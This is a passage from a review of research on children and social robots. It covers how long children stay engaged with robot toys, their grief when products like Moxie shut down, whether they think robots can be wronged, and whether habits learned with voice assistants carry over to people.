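Shorter studies can give a more positive impression. In *The Effects of Social Presence and Familiarity on Children–Robot Interactions*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023) followed 14 children, averaging about 11 years old, who spent seven or eight minutes a day with a small talking robot for four days. That totaled about half an hour, roughly what the Cozmo children spent on their first day. The children's sense of the robot's presence did not change, but their rapport with it grew. Five others dropped out or could not finish, some because they asked to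 stop.

### Robots at school and nursery

The older long trials took place in groups, where a robot competes with fewer toys but is shared among many children. Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007), in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School*, put a humanoid robot called Robovie in a classroom. It recognised children by radio tags and called them by name. Its behaviour towards each child changed as they spent more time together, and it confided personal matters only to children who had known it for a long time. The team reports that Robovie kept interacting with many of the children for the full two months and seemed to have made friends with them.

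Zhao and McEwen, who say the same trial lasted nine weeks, emphasize different findings. The children were very excited at first, then played with Robovie less often. By the eighth week they treated it as an ordinary member of the class, and together they made a noticeboard about its character. Both accounts can be true, since children can play with a classmate less and still regard him as one of the class. But the trial had no plainer version of Robovie for comparison, so it cannot show whether Robovie's use of names and confidences kept the children coming back.

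The trial with the youngest children took place in 2005, when Fumihide Tanaka and his colleagues brought QRIO, a humanoid robot about 23 inches tall, into a nursery class of toddlers aged 18 to 24 months for 45 sessions over five months. The quality of the toddlers' interaction with QRIO improved over the first 27 sessions. It deteriorated over the next 15, after the researchers reprogrammed the robot to behave predictably, and improved again in the last three, after they restored its full range of behaviour. By then the toddlers were treating it more like another child than like a toy. Zhao and McEwen cite the trial as a case of interest fading over about two months, but Tanaka's team recorded a recovery after the decline.

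The toddlers' interest revived when QRIO's behaviour was restored, so time alone probably didn't cause the decline. Much of it seems to have come from the robot's predictability. That conclusion rests on one class with one robot, and the recovery covered only three sessions, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

Kühne and colleagues describe a study by van den Berghe and others of 104 five-year-olds, who fall between the toddlers and the Cozmo children in age. The children had seven language lessons with a Nao robot over three weeks. On average, their view of how human the robot was did not change, but 35 children came to see it as less human and 25 as more human. The decline was stronger in younger children. This is surprising if one expects the youngest children to believe longest that a robot is alive, although three weeks of lessons is not much like living with a toy.

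### The owl on the shelf

None of these trials lasted more than five months. The longest follow-up is of the reading robot Luka, which Toronto families took home when their children were three to six. Zhao and McEwen returned to the families in the spring of 2025, when the children were seven to ten. They asked where the robot was, when anyone had last switched it on, and why the family had kept it. They also had the children draw themselves with Luka then and now.

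Eighteen of the 19 families still had their Luka robot. They reported that use had dropped sharply after the first year and then settled at a low level, so most children had drifted away from Luka much as the Dutch children drifted away from Cozmo, only more slowly. Even so, twelve families spoke of the robot with affection or as if it were a person. Eight children said it was like a friend or a member of the family, and ten wondered aloud whether it had feelings or got lonely, mostly with a sheepish laugh. About half the families still used it now and then for stories or jokes, often with a younger brother or sister. An eight-year-old called Emma now played teacher, with Luka as her pupil.

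Two of the stories come closer to attachment than anything in the Cozmo papers. Ella, who was eight and afraid of the dark, took Luka to her room and had it tell a story or play soft music because, her mother said, "it makes her feel like someone's there." Bowlby called this kind of comfort-seeking when frightened a safe haven. The interviews do not show whether she would have chosen Luka over her mother, and a night-light might have given her some of the same comfort. Ethan, who was nine, wept when the family let the battery run flat, and cried "He's dead! We killed him!" He calmed down when Luka started up again.

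Zhao and McEwen write that children in ten of the families, and occasionally parents, appeared to form an attachment to Luka as "a transitional object or attachment figure". A transitional object is something like a comfort blanket, so the phrase covers two quite different relationships. Most of the evidence fits a transitional object better. Mira, another of the children, kept Luka on a shelf with her storybooks and special toys because she liked knowing they were there, rather than to play with them.

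Only one family had parted with Luka. They were moving to a smaller flat, and the daughter, who had stopped using the robot, did not much mind giving it to a younger cousin. Her mother thought she had always seen Luka more as a tool than a friend. One family is too little evidence to conclude that children who see a robot as a friend hold on to it. The paper is also inconsistent about this family. Elsewhere it describes the same mother explaining what the robot symbolises, and a name plaque made by the child hanging over it.

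The families had volunteered for a robot study, so they were probably fonder of technology than most. They were also recalling four years in one interview, and memories of a beloved childhood robot can easily become more positive over time, particularly when the researchers have come back to ask about it. The study still shows that a child can almost stop using a robot and continue to care about it, which usage time alone would not have shown.

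### When the maker pulls the plug

Luka's basic functions did not depend on a company's servers, so families could let the relationship fade at their own pace, but Moxie's owners could not. Moxie, a robot with an animated face for children aged five to ten, used a language model to hold open conversations about their interests and feelings. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after an investor pulled out. All of Moxie's abilities needed a constant cloud connection, so the robots would stop working, probably within days. The robot had cost $799, and Embodied offered no refunds, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

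Parents posted videos of their children crying as they heard that Moxie would be switched off. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* also describes a farewell filmed by an owner, Heather. Unlike a stuffed animal, the robot could respond to her. Heather asked whether she should keep it on her shelf afterwards, and Moxie said that would be nice. When she told it she loved it, it said it loved her too and asked whether she had a special memory to share before they said goodbye.

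Some years earlier, the makers of Jibo, a family robot, had also withdrawn it. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* quotes a letter signed by Maddy, who thanked Jibo for being her friend and promised to always love it. Zhao and McEwen mention owners in Japan who held funerals for their Aibo robot dogs after Sony ended support.

These press reports and social media posts show that some people, including some children, were very upset. They don't show how many, because a video of a child who didn't mind would probably not have become popular.

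The main academic study of the Moxie closure does not fill this gap. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found 11 videos directly about the shutdown on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They showed four of these, all of children in distress, to 72 American adults and asked who was to blame and whether the service should have to continue. The adults divided responsibility among the company, its developers and marketers, parents and the government, and were almost evenly split on whether the service should continue. Some saw the loss as an ordinary lesson of childhood, like the death of a pet.

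Yang and colleagues did not question any of the affected families, partly to avoid harming grieving children, but they call for interviews once some time has passed. Their paper uses the term "robotic bereavement" and describes the children's suffering as severe, but the evidence for this is the videos, which they selected for distress. Researchers would have to study Moxie's owners to learn how long the sadness lasted, whether the children who cried had still been playing with the robot every week, and whether any of them lost sleep or looked for a replacement. Some families may have lost less, because the OpenMoxie project let people with programming skills keep basic functions running at home.

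### Does fading novelty rule out a lasting bond?

The Dutch figures may reassure parents worried about talking toys. Fewer than a third of children were still playing steadily after eight weeks, which seems to leave little time for an attachment to form. Similarly, Tanaka's team noted that people seldom spent more than ten hours in total with the commercial robots of the time before losing interest.

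The argument works much better for play than for bonds. A child may ignore a comfort blanket all day and be inconsolable when it is missing at bedtime. Attachment in Bowlby's sense also depends on familiarity. Babies become attached to the people they know best, long after those people have stopped being a novelty. When the first excitement ends, the child may have lost interest, or the robot may have become a settled part of life. Both happened in the studies. The Amsterdam children never had to part with their robots, so nobody learned how many would have missed them.

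Averages can also hide the children who matter most to this question. Nearly 30% of the Cozmo group kept playing throughout, but nobody has reported whether they felt closer to the robot by the end than the children who stopped. Chen and colleagues describe a study of adults with a home robot. Those who used it for more than six months reported a firm attachment, while a group who had expected more of it gave up early. Children may well divide in a similar way.

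There are good reasons to expect children's initial interest to last longer with toys that remember and converse. Cozmo had a fixed set of games and could not talk, and the QRIO trial suggests that toddlers tire of a robot they can predict. A language model can produce a new story every evening and respond to whatever the child says. The school experiment with the robot Hero suggested that remembering a child also helps. But most of the Dutch children gave up Cozmo because of other toys and a lack of motivation, and a talking toy still has to compete with a football and a tablet. A toy that often misunderstands a four-year-old may also become tiresome faster than a game that works.

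Moxie comes closest to a test, because it could converse and some families may have owned one for as long as four years. Some children cried over its shutdown, which suggests that some bonds had outlasted the novelty, but nobody knows how many Moxies were already unused when the servers closed, so it is unclear whether those children were typical. No panel study like Amsterdam's has yet followed children with a toy that runs on a language model, and the Dutch children were several years older than many of the children now receiving such toys. Eight-year-olds usually lost interest in Cozmo within a month, but that doesn't show that four-year-olds will lose interest in these toys as quickly.

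## Do children think a robot can be wronged?

When the battery of his family's reading robot ran out, nine-year-old Ethan cried that they had killed it. He seems to have felt that something bad had happened to the robot itself. A thing has moral standing if people can wrong it and its treatment matters for its own sake. Smashing a boy's bicycle wrongs only the boy, but kicking his dog also wrongs the dog. Psychologists have tried several ways to find out whether children see a robot as more like the bicycle or the dog. Most of them leave the separate question of whether anyone really can wrong a robot to philosophers.

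### Robovie goes into the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes the most thorough experiment. Ninety children in Seattle, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, the humanoid robot that Kanda's team had earlier put in a Japanese classroom. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that blocked its way, and complimented the child's shoes but got the colour wrong. They played I Spy, and then the robot asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave.

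During the next round, another experimenter walked in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this was unfair because it hadn't had enough guesses. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and the game didn't matter to it. Robovie said the game did matter to it and the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there".

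The first experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. Of the 90 children, 54% said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person in a similar situation and none for a broom. But a child can call something "not all right" for many reasons, so the researchers applied three tests for a moral judgment. The child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and that the reason was unfairness or harm to the victim. For Robovie, 31% of the children met all three. Only 74% met them for a person, so the tests are strict, and the 31% probably understates how many children were concerned for Robovie.

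Children were much more willing to protect Robovie from hurt than to give it freedom. The table shows the percentage of each age group that gave each answer.

| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| I might go to Robovie for comfort if sad | 53 | 60 | 52 |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 |
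| It was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 |
| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| It should have the vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 |

Across all ages, 77% said Robovie could be their friend, yet only 14% thought nobody could own it and 11% thought nobody could sell it. The children seem to have thought of Robovie partly as they might think of a dog, which a family can buy but can also mistreat. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not".

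The researchers also asked about a world with no people, only robots like Robovie, where aliens land and take the robots away. In this case, 63% of the children said it was wrong to sell the robots, and 79% said it was wrong to crush them for scrap. Kahn and colleagues meant the story to remove human interests from the question, so that any remaining concern would be for the robots. But the aliens also took robots that had never belonged to them, and children may have seen the robots as the people of that world. It's hard to know which figure on selling, 11% or 63%, is closer to what a child thinks about the robot at home.

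The 15-year-olds were clearly more sceptical, averaging 5.6 on a scale of 14 moral questions, compared with 8.3 for the 9-year-olds and 8.9 for the 12-year-olds. When the researchers sorted children by their overall pattern of answers, 14 of the 30 oldest fell into the group that saw little mind, friendship or moral standing in Robovie, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. Kahn and colleagues stress that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a partly moral being, but that is a generous reading, since only 37% of the age group objected to putting Robovie in the closet.

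Every child heard Robovie plead not to be put in the closet, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the robot's complaints from that of the friendly 15 minutes before them. It also measured children's concern minutes after they met the robot, when a novelty effect is strongest. Most children also thought Robovie was acting on its own. When the interviewer mentioned another child's suspicion that a person at a computer was controlling it, 81% said that child was wrong.

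### Planning and feeling

Adults think of mental life as having two sides, agency (the ability to plan, remember and control oneself) and experience (the ability to feel things such as fear or hunger). In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed that people blame a being for its misdeeds if they think it has agency, and want to protect it from harm if they think it has experience. Adults in the study rated a robot as having some agency and very little experience.

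Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), asked when children come to think a robot can be wronged. They ran three experiments with 415 children and one with 156 adults. In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Some children were told Drew was another boy, some that he was a robot and the rest that he was a toy bear. The researchers then told the adults the same stories. These are the average ratings, from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot".

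| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: Drew has agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: Drew has experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: it hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: Drew has agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: Drew has experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: it hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children thought the robot had as much agency as the boy but less capacity for experience. They also thought someone who attacked the robot deserved about as much punishment as someone who attacked the boy. Adults thought the robot could plan but felt almost nothing, and rated it no more hurt than the bear. Surprisingly, children rated the bear 2.04 out of 3 for hurt, and when the researchers counted only yes and no answers, children did not reliably distinguish between the three victims. Some of them must have been playing along with the story.

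The third experiment was better designed to test the effect of age. Each of 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged all three victims, and the question changed from whether the act hurt Drew to whether it was okay, because a child can think that something suffers without caring. Overall, children thought it slightly more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and much more acceptable to mistreat the bear. The gap between robot and boy widened with age. Older children attributed less agency to robots than younger children did, and especially less experience. The experience children attributed to a victim also predicted their moral judgments better than the agency they attributed to it, which fits the idea that people protect what they think can feel.

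In the last experiment, 151 children aged 5 to 10 could act on their opinions. Each child had four tokens to keep or give away, and could exchange any they kept for a prize. They played separately with a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock as the recipient. The researchers expected the boy to receive most, then the robot, then the bear and the rock. Children gave reliably less to the rock than to the boy or the robot, but no other difference between recipients was reliable, so they did not clearly favour the boy over the robot or the bear. Older children gave less to the robot, bear and rock, relative to the boy, than younger children did. Children who thought a recipient had more of a mind gave it slightly more.

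The token game adds less support than it seems to. If giving tokens to the robot shows moral concern, so does giving them to the bear, and some children also gave tokens to the rock. Reinecke and colleagues admit that children may have been more generous because an adult was watching, and suggest letting them give in private.

Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023), in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, found a sharper distinction between robots and children by asking about fairness. They told 273 children aged 4 to 9 about someone who gave a leftover item to one child rather than throw it away, which left either another child or a robot with less. Children thought the unequal split was fairer when a robot got less. In the second of two experiments, after watching a video of the robot's jerky movements, children also expected the robot to be less upset than a child, and this difference was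 larger among older children.

However, concern for robots does not fall with age in every study. Ayalon and colleagues describe a study in which Kristyn Sommer and others showed children aged 4 to 10 various beings and objects, then harmed each one by putting a box over it. Older children were more accepting of harm to lifeless objects and animal-like robots, but concern for humanoid robots was the same at every age. A robot's shape may matter, or covering a robot with a box may seem a different kind of harm from pushing it over.

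### Alexa, a vacuum cleaner and a robot dog

Many children have a voice assistant at home but few have a humanoid robot, so Teresa Flanagan, Gavin Wong and Tamar Kushnir asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner as well as the small humanoid Nao. Neuroscience News' *Kids Judge Alexa Smarter Than Roomba, but Say Both Deserve Kindness* reports that the children, who were visiting a science museum, watched a 20-second clip of each device. They thought that neither Alexa nor Roomba would feel a pinch, but that Alexa, unlike Roomba, could think and could get upset if someone was mean to it. Children of all ages still said it was wrong to hit or yell at either one, though the older they were, the more they thought a person was free to do it.

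The children saw hardly any mind in Roomba but still thought people should treat it well, which is in some tension with Reinecke's finding that children protect what they think can feel. Their reasons help explain why. One 10-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another 10-year-old said that the robot would feel really sad. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish the first child's worry about damage from the second's concern for the robot.

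In research on robot dogs, it has been hard from the start to tell whether children object to harming a robot for its own sake or because it would be a waste. Sony's Aibo, which cost about $1,500, could chase a ball and learn from how people treated it. *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which 72 children aged 7 to 15 played with an Aibo for 45 minutes and with a live Australian Shepherd for another 45. They were no more likely to say it was okay to hit the robot than the real dog. Across five questions, 76% of the children gave the robot moral standing and 86% gave it to the live dog. But two of those questions asked whether it was okay to throw the dog in the garbage and whether it was okay to destroy it. Kahn's team later pointed out that a child might object to destroying an expensive computer simply because it would be a waste.

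Adults who owned an Aibo seem to have had less moral regard for it than the children did. When Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed more than 3,000 posts from online forums about the robot, 60% credited it with mental states and 12% with moral standing. These figures aren't directly comparable with the children's, because an interviewer asked each child outright, while owners wrote about whatever they liked. An owner who thought it wrong to kick an Aibo may never have had a reason to post about it.

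*Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004) is the only one of these robot dog studies to include children as young as many of today's AI toy owners. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues watched 80 children aged about three to six play with an Aibo and a stuffed dog. When questioned, 63% of the children gave the Aibo moral standing and 67% gave it to the stuffed dog, and about two-thirds said that each had mental states. But when they played, the children were rough with the stuffed dog 184 times and with the robot 39 times. They moved the stuffed dog about and gave it a voice 207 times, but did this with the robot only 20 times.

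The children tried to get a response from the robot, an Aibo, 683 times, for example by putting a ball in front of it and telling it to kick, compared with 180 times for the stuffed dog. They may have handled the Aibo more gently mainly because they were afraid of it, rather than out of respect for a being that acts by itself. They were startled by the Aibo or wary of it 143 times, but reacted this way to the stuffed dog only once.

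A physical body also seems to affect whether children think a robot can be wronged. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) had 120 children aged 8 to 9 and 14 to 15 meet either a humanoid robot sold to families or a similar character on a screen. Someone working with the researcher then hit the robot or the character with a book. Most children thought hitting the robot was morally wrong, and they were less likely to think so about the character. The younger children objected more than the older ones in both cases. Because Shen assigned children to the robot or the character at random, the difference between the two is better established than most in the field. It could still reflect concern about damage to property, since the book could dent the robot but not the character.

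### Children who kick robots

Children are on their best behaviour when a friendly researcher interviews them, but in an Osaka shopping mall, Japanese researchers saw how children treated a robot when few adults were paying attention. They sent a remotely operated Robovie on patrol, and it politely asked anyone in its way to step aside. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and their colleagues, reports that children persistently blocked the robot, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. One child called it an idiot eight times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. The worst abuse came from groups of children with no adults nearby, so the team reduced it by programming the robot to avoid people shorter than 1.4 metres and head for taller ones.

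Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues then interviewed 23 of the children who had attacked the robot. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% described it as human-like and 13% as machine-like, and that half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Many of these children therefore abused the robot even though they thought it might suffer, not because they saw it as an object. Common reasons were enjoyment and curiosity about how the robot would react.

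In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) tested whether a robot could discourage children from blocking its path by expressing anger. Each of 23 children aged 7 to 9 took four short breaks from arithmetic in a room where a robot was patrolling. An adult showed the child how to block the robot, invited the child to try, and then sat down in a corner. In one break the robot only asked the child to move. In the other three it acted furious, quietly angry or scolding. Children blocked the robot about three times on average when it acted furious, compared with almost five times when it only asked them to move. Quiet anger and scolding made no reliable difference, and fury did not reliably shorten the total time children spent in the way.

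Afterwards, 15 of the 23 children said that at least some of the robots had looked troubled. Only four said they had felt sorry for the robots, while 13 spoke of curiosity or amusement. "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity," one said. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary, though they didn't measure this. The adult had invited the children to get in the way, so the experiment is better evidence of what stops children who have permission than of how cruel they are.

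This shows that a child who says a robot can be hurt may not treat it any better for that reason. It doesn't show that the children's moral answers in interviews were false, since children also hit their brothers and sisters, and nobody concludes from this that they doubt siblings feel pain.

### Do children mean what they say?

The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people who behave socially towards robots respond to a character without believing in it, as a theatre audience does with King Lear. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children in the Robovie study kept to their views through an interview of nearly an hour in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite an experiment with the robot dinosaur Pleo by Rachel Severson, one of the Robovie researchers. Whenever children aged 7 and 10 said that something had feelings, she asked whether they had to pretend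 that it did. Children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who had said Pleo could feel said they were not pretending.

That is good evidence for school-age children and a lifelike robot. It doesn't extend to preschoolers, who in the 2004 Aibo study gave a robot and a stuffed dog almost identical moral standing. It also doesn't explain why children told Reinecke's team that name-calling had hurt a toy bear. Younger children may have been playing along with the adult who was asking, or they may really extend moral concern to almost anything with a face. Reinecke and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but point out that a child who is only pretending has no reason to give a rock a token that could help buy a prize. The evidence about what four-year-olds believe about talking toys is therefore weak.

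Politeness to the interviewer is harder to rule out. In the Robovie study, more than half of the nine-year-olds said the robot should be able to vote for president, which sounds more like a wish to give the kind answer than a considered view. Yet 81% of the children disagreed when the interviewer suggested that a person was controlling Robovie, and children eager to please would have been less likely to do that. Some children were being polite to the robot itself. More than half didn't correct its mistake about the colour of their shoes, and many of these explained that they hadn't wanted to be rude or that the moment was awkward. The case for politeness is strongest where an adult watched children give tokens away, and it is also supported by the finding that abuse at the mall was rare when adults were near. Measuring how much politeness affects children's answers would require a study in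 which they answered in private.

Concern for property may well explain much of what children say about Roomba or about throwing away an Aibo. It explains much less of what they say about putting Robovie in a closet, because that does the robot no damage, and 44% of the children gave a reason based on Robovie's feelings or on fairness to it. Eight of the 90 children gave Robovie high moral standing while seeing little mind or friendship in it, and some of these may have been thinking of respect for other people's things. Among the rest, children who were concerned about Robovie also tended to believe it had feelings.

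The most plausible account is that many children aged about nine to twelve feel real but limited concern for a robot that seems to have feelings. They object when someone is unkind or unfair to it but accept that someone can buy it. This account rests mostly on one study and a robot that begged. In children under six, researchers have not been able to distinguish concern from play.

### Why the drop with age is hard to read

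In nearly all of these studies, older children see less mind or moral standing in robots than younger children do. But the studies compared different age groups and did not follow the same children as they grew, so they can't show that a four-year-old who worries about her talking bear will stop worrying by the time she is ten.

The 15-year-olds who met Robovie were born in the 1990s, before any child could grow up with Alexa. Their scepticism may come from their age, or from a childhood in which robots were mostly film characters. The nine-year-olds who met Robovie may have held different views from these teenagers when they turned 15. Kahn and colleagues suggest that adolescence may be the most sceptical time of life, but they did not interview adults. Reinecke and colleagues found that adults were more sceptical than children, but those adults had also grown up without talking machines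 at home.

Even if children's moral concern for robots does fall with age, the reason may have little to do with robots. In *When development constricts our moral circle* (2025), Marshall, Wilks and colleagues review evidence that young children's moral concern often starts wide and narrows. In one study, American children aged five to nine tended to choose saving two dogs over one person, while adults chose saving one person over 100 dogs. Young children in several countries also thought that strangers were as obliged to help a hurt child as the child's friends or parents were. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to help, but older children in Uganda were even more likely than younger ones to say that strangers should. Marshall and colleagues suggest that children pick up the norms around them and learn that helping can mean giving something up.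 If the same is true of robots, the drop in concern depends partly on what adults and friends say about them, which may be different for a generation that grows up with talking toys.

Familiarity could weaken or sustain children's belief that a robot has a mind. The Dutch children who kept a Cozmo robot for eight weeks saw slightly less mind in it after the first day, and a toy that says the same five things soon looks like a machine. But a toy that greets a child by name every morning and says it missed her might preserve the belief for years. Finding out which happens would require a panel study that asks children with such toys questions like those in the Robovie interview.

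### Practice in kindness, or a mistake about who can suffer

If children's moral concern for robots is real, some people would be pleased to see a child stop a friend from shouting at one, because the child has noticed distress and acted on it. Kahn and colleagues make the most careful case for this view. They imagine an eight-year-old whose robot looks after him every day after school and does whatever he says. He gets used to being the master and misses out on the give-and-take through which children learn fairness from one another. A robot that sometimes refuses, complains when he cheats and asks for its turn would give him some of that. Robovie did something similar when it protested about losing its turn and being put in the closet.

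Children respond when a robot shows feelings. In a pilot study in Paris, *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), 22 schoolchildren chose beads for a necklace while a robot looked happy or sad about each choice. When the robot looked sad, children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 trials. They were free to ignore it, so this may be a small act of consideration. But they may also have taken a frown, in a game with an adult present, to mean "wrong answer", and the study had no comparison, such as a red light, that could rule this out.

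Kindness to robots may also come from experience with pets. Ayalon and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary, who told some children aged five and seven that a robot dog moved by itself. Of these children, those who had a real dog at home were more likely to treat the robot kindly. They seem to apply the gentleness they learned with a living animal to a machine. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether children who start with a machine learn to be gentle with animals, which is the more important question for owners of AI toys.

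The opposing view is that children would be practising moral care on the wrong object. In the preschool study, Kahn and colleagues argued that caring about a robot is a weak imitation of moral care, since most of the children knew it wasn't alive. They compared it to love for an old car, whose owner may cry when it is junked but first developed such feelings for living beings. Friedman and colleagues worried that people, and children in particular, would accept robot pets without the responsibilities that come with real ones. A hamster will die if its owner forgets to feed it, but a robot hamster will only need charging, so the child never has to learn that neglect can do permanent harm.

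A toy that says it is scared also tells the child something false, if the philosophers whom Kahn's team cite are right that robots have no feelings. Robovie's fear of the dark was scripted. Designers therefore face a dilemma that Kahn and colleagues admit they can't resolve. If a robot lets children treat it as a thing, they may learn to treat people the same way, but if it demands moral treatment, it makes claims that nobody can back up. The team does not discuss a robot that stops playing after rough treatment but doesn't say it is hurt. Such a robot might still teach children to take turns, though some would probably think its feelings were hurt anyway.

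How much a mistake about feelings would matter depends on how the child acts on it. Believing that a bear feels lonely does little harm if it leads a girl to tuck it in at night, but more if she stays in to keep it company when a friend comes to the door. School-age children mostly rank people first. In their case, 98% objected to putting a person in a closet, and 54% objected to putting the robot Robovie there. The ranking is less certain among younger children, who readily put dogs ahead of people and gave a robot as many tokens as they gave a boy. Reinecke and colleagues leave open what children would do if protecting a robot meant failing to protect a person.

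## Do habits learned with a machine carry over to people?

A child can bark an order at Alexa, interrupt the reply and leave out "please", and the song still plays. Many parents worry that their children will start talking to people the same way. Most children say it is wrong to yell at Alexa, but that belief may not do much to stop the habit from carrying over, because people often do things out of habit that they think are wrong.

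Ananya Arora and Anmol Arora raised this worry in a child health journal in *Effects of smart voice control devices on children* (2022). According to BMJ's *Voice control smart devices may hinder social/ emotional development*, Anmol Arora argued that the devices can't teach children to behave politely, because a child doesn't have to say "please" or "thank you" to them or think about her tone of voice. A person would usually let her know if she behaved badly towards them, but a smart speaker can't.

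The Guardian described the article on voice assistants and children as "new research", although BMJ's press release had labelled it as opinion, according to Full Fact's *Article on impact of voice assistants on children is not ‘new research’*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to an opinion piece on voice-controlled devices and child development*, Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge objected that the argument rested largely on news reports and anecdotes. The psychologist Pete Etchells said he knew of no evidence that the devices harm empathy or compassion. Neither said the devices had been shown to be harmless, and Orben said scientists knew little about their effects on children.

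People commonly worry that rudeness to machines could carry over to people. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because they thought such behaviour might harm other people and the person being rude. Their agreement doesn't show that this carry-over happens.

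### Teaching children to say "bungo"

To test carry-over, researchers need a habit that a child could have learned only from a machine. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) invented one for *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* They invited 22 children aged five to ten to a lab, each with a parent. Each child first chatted with an animated character on a tablet, while a hidden researcher supplied the character's lines through a synthetic voice. The character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. From then on, its speech became very slow about once a minute and stayed that way until the child said the word. All 22 children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder.

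The child then talked to a second character, which also slowed down but never mentioned "bungo". Next, the researcher left the room, and the parent, who was in on the experiment, occasionally spoke slowly during an ordinary chat. The researcher came back to interview the child and asked three of the questions slowly. Finally, parents tried slowing down again at home and emailed the team about what happened.

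| Who spoke slowly | Children tested | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Parent, in the lab | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| Researcher | 22 | 4 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 20 | 11 (55%) |

Only 19 children appear in the second row because three parents forgot to slow down or ran out of time.

The children said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, often laughing, so the numbers for parents may not reflect simple carry-over. One boy answered his mother by speaking slowly himself, and she said "bungo" back to him. Several parents described the word as a private or inside joke. Six children were surprised that a parent was acting like the characters, and two were upset. One of the two told her mother that she was turning into the robots, then looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help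 her?"

With the researcher, most children waited patiently for each slow question to end. Some grinned or glanced at their parent, so they had probably noticed the slow speech. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children easily pick up a routine from a machine but are selective about where they use it. This fits older research they cite, in which two-year-olds adjusted their speech for an unfamiliar adult and very young bilingual children switched to their listener's language.

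The study's design may partly explain why children said "bungo" less to the researcher than to a parent. The researcher always came last and slowed down for only three questions in a fairly formal interview, so children had fewer chances to say the word than in five minutes alone with a parent, and more reason to behave. No children learned the word from a person, so the experiment can't show whether habits spread more easily from machines than from a cousin or a teacher.

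The study's larger limitation for worried parents is that "bungo" is a nonsense word and is not rude. The children practised it for part of a single session, which lasted 46 minutes on average, while a child may give Alexa orders for years. The technology news site GeekWire pointed out that the study did not directly test whether an abrupt tone carries over. Alexis Hiniker told the University of Washington that her message to parents was "not to worry", but that talking to devices might still subtly influence a child's tone or choice of words.

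The study also didn't test how children speak to younger siblings, the listeners a bossy child is most likely to order around. Hiniker and colleagues cite research in which speakers softened their requests to people of higher status and were more coercive with people of lower status. The listeners in this experiment were a parent and an adult researcher, who both outrank a seven-year-old. A child who learns from Alexa that some listeners do as they are told may try giving orders to a little brother first.

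### A different voice for Alexa

Children also sound different when they talk to a device. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared how 117 Americans, a mix of adults and children aged 7 to 12, spoke to an Amazon Echo and to a person in the same room. The device and the experimenter followed the same script, asking the same questions, confirming some words correctly and pretending to mishear others at the same rate. Any difference in how people spoke was therefore unlikely to come from what the listener had said.

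Adults and children both used longer, higher-pitched sentences with Alexa. Children raised their pitch more than adults did, and raised it further after Alexa seemed to mishear them. People make similar changes when they talk over background noise. Cohn and colleagues infer that the children were working harder because they expected Alexa to misunderstand them. The children had reason to expect this, since in one test the team cites, a voice assistant responded correctly to only about half the queries from children aged five to ten.

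Children and adults gave a similar spread of answers when asked whether Alexa seemed like a real person, so a greater tendency to see Alexa as human probably doesn't explain the children's higher pitch.

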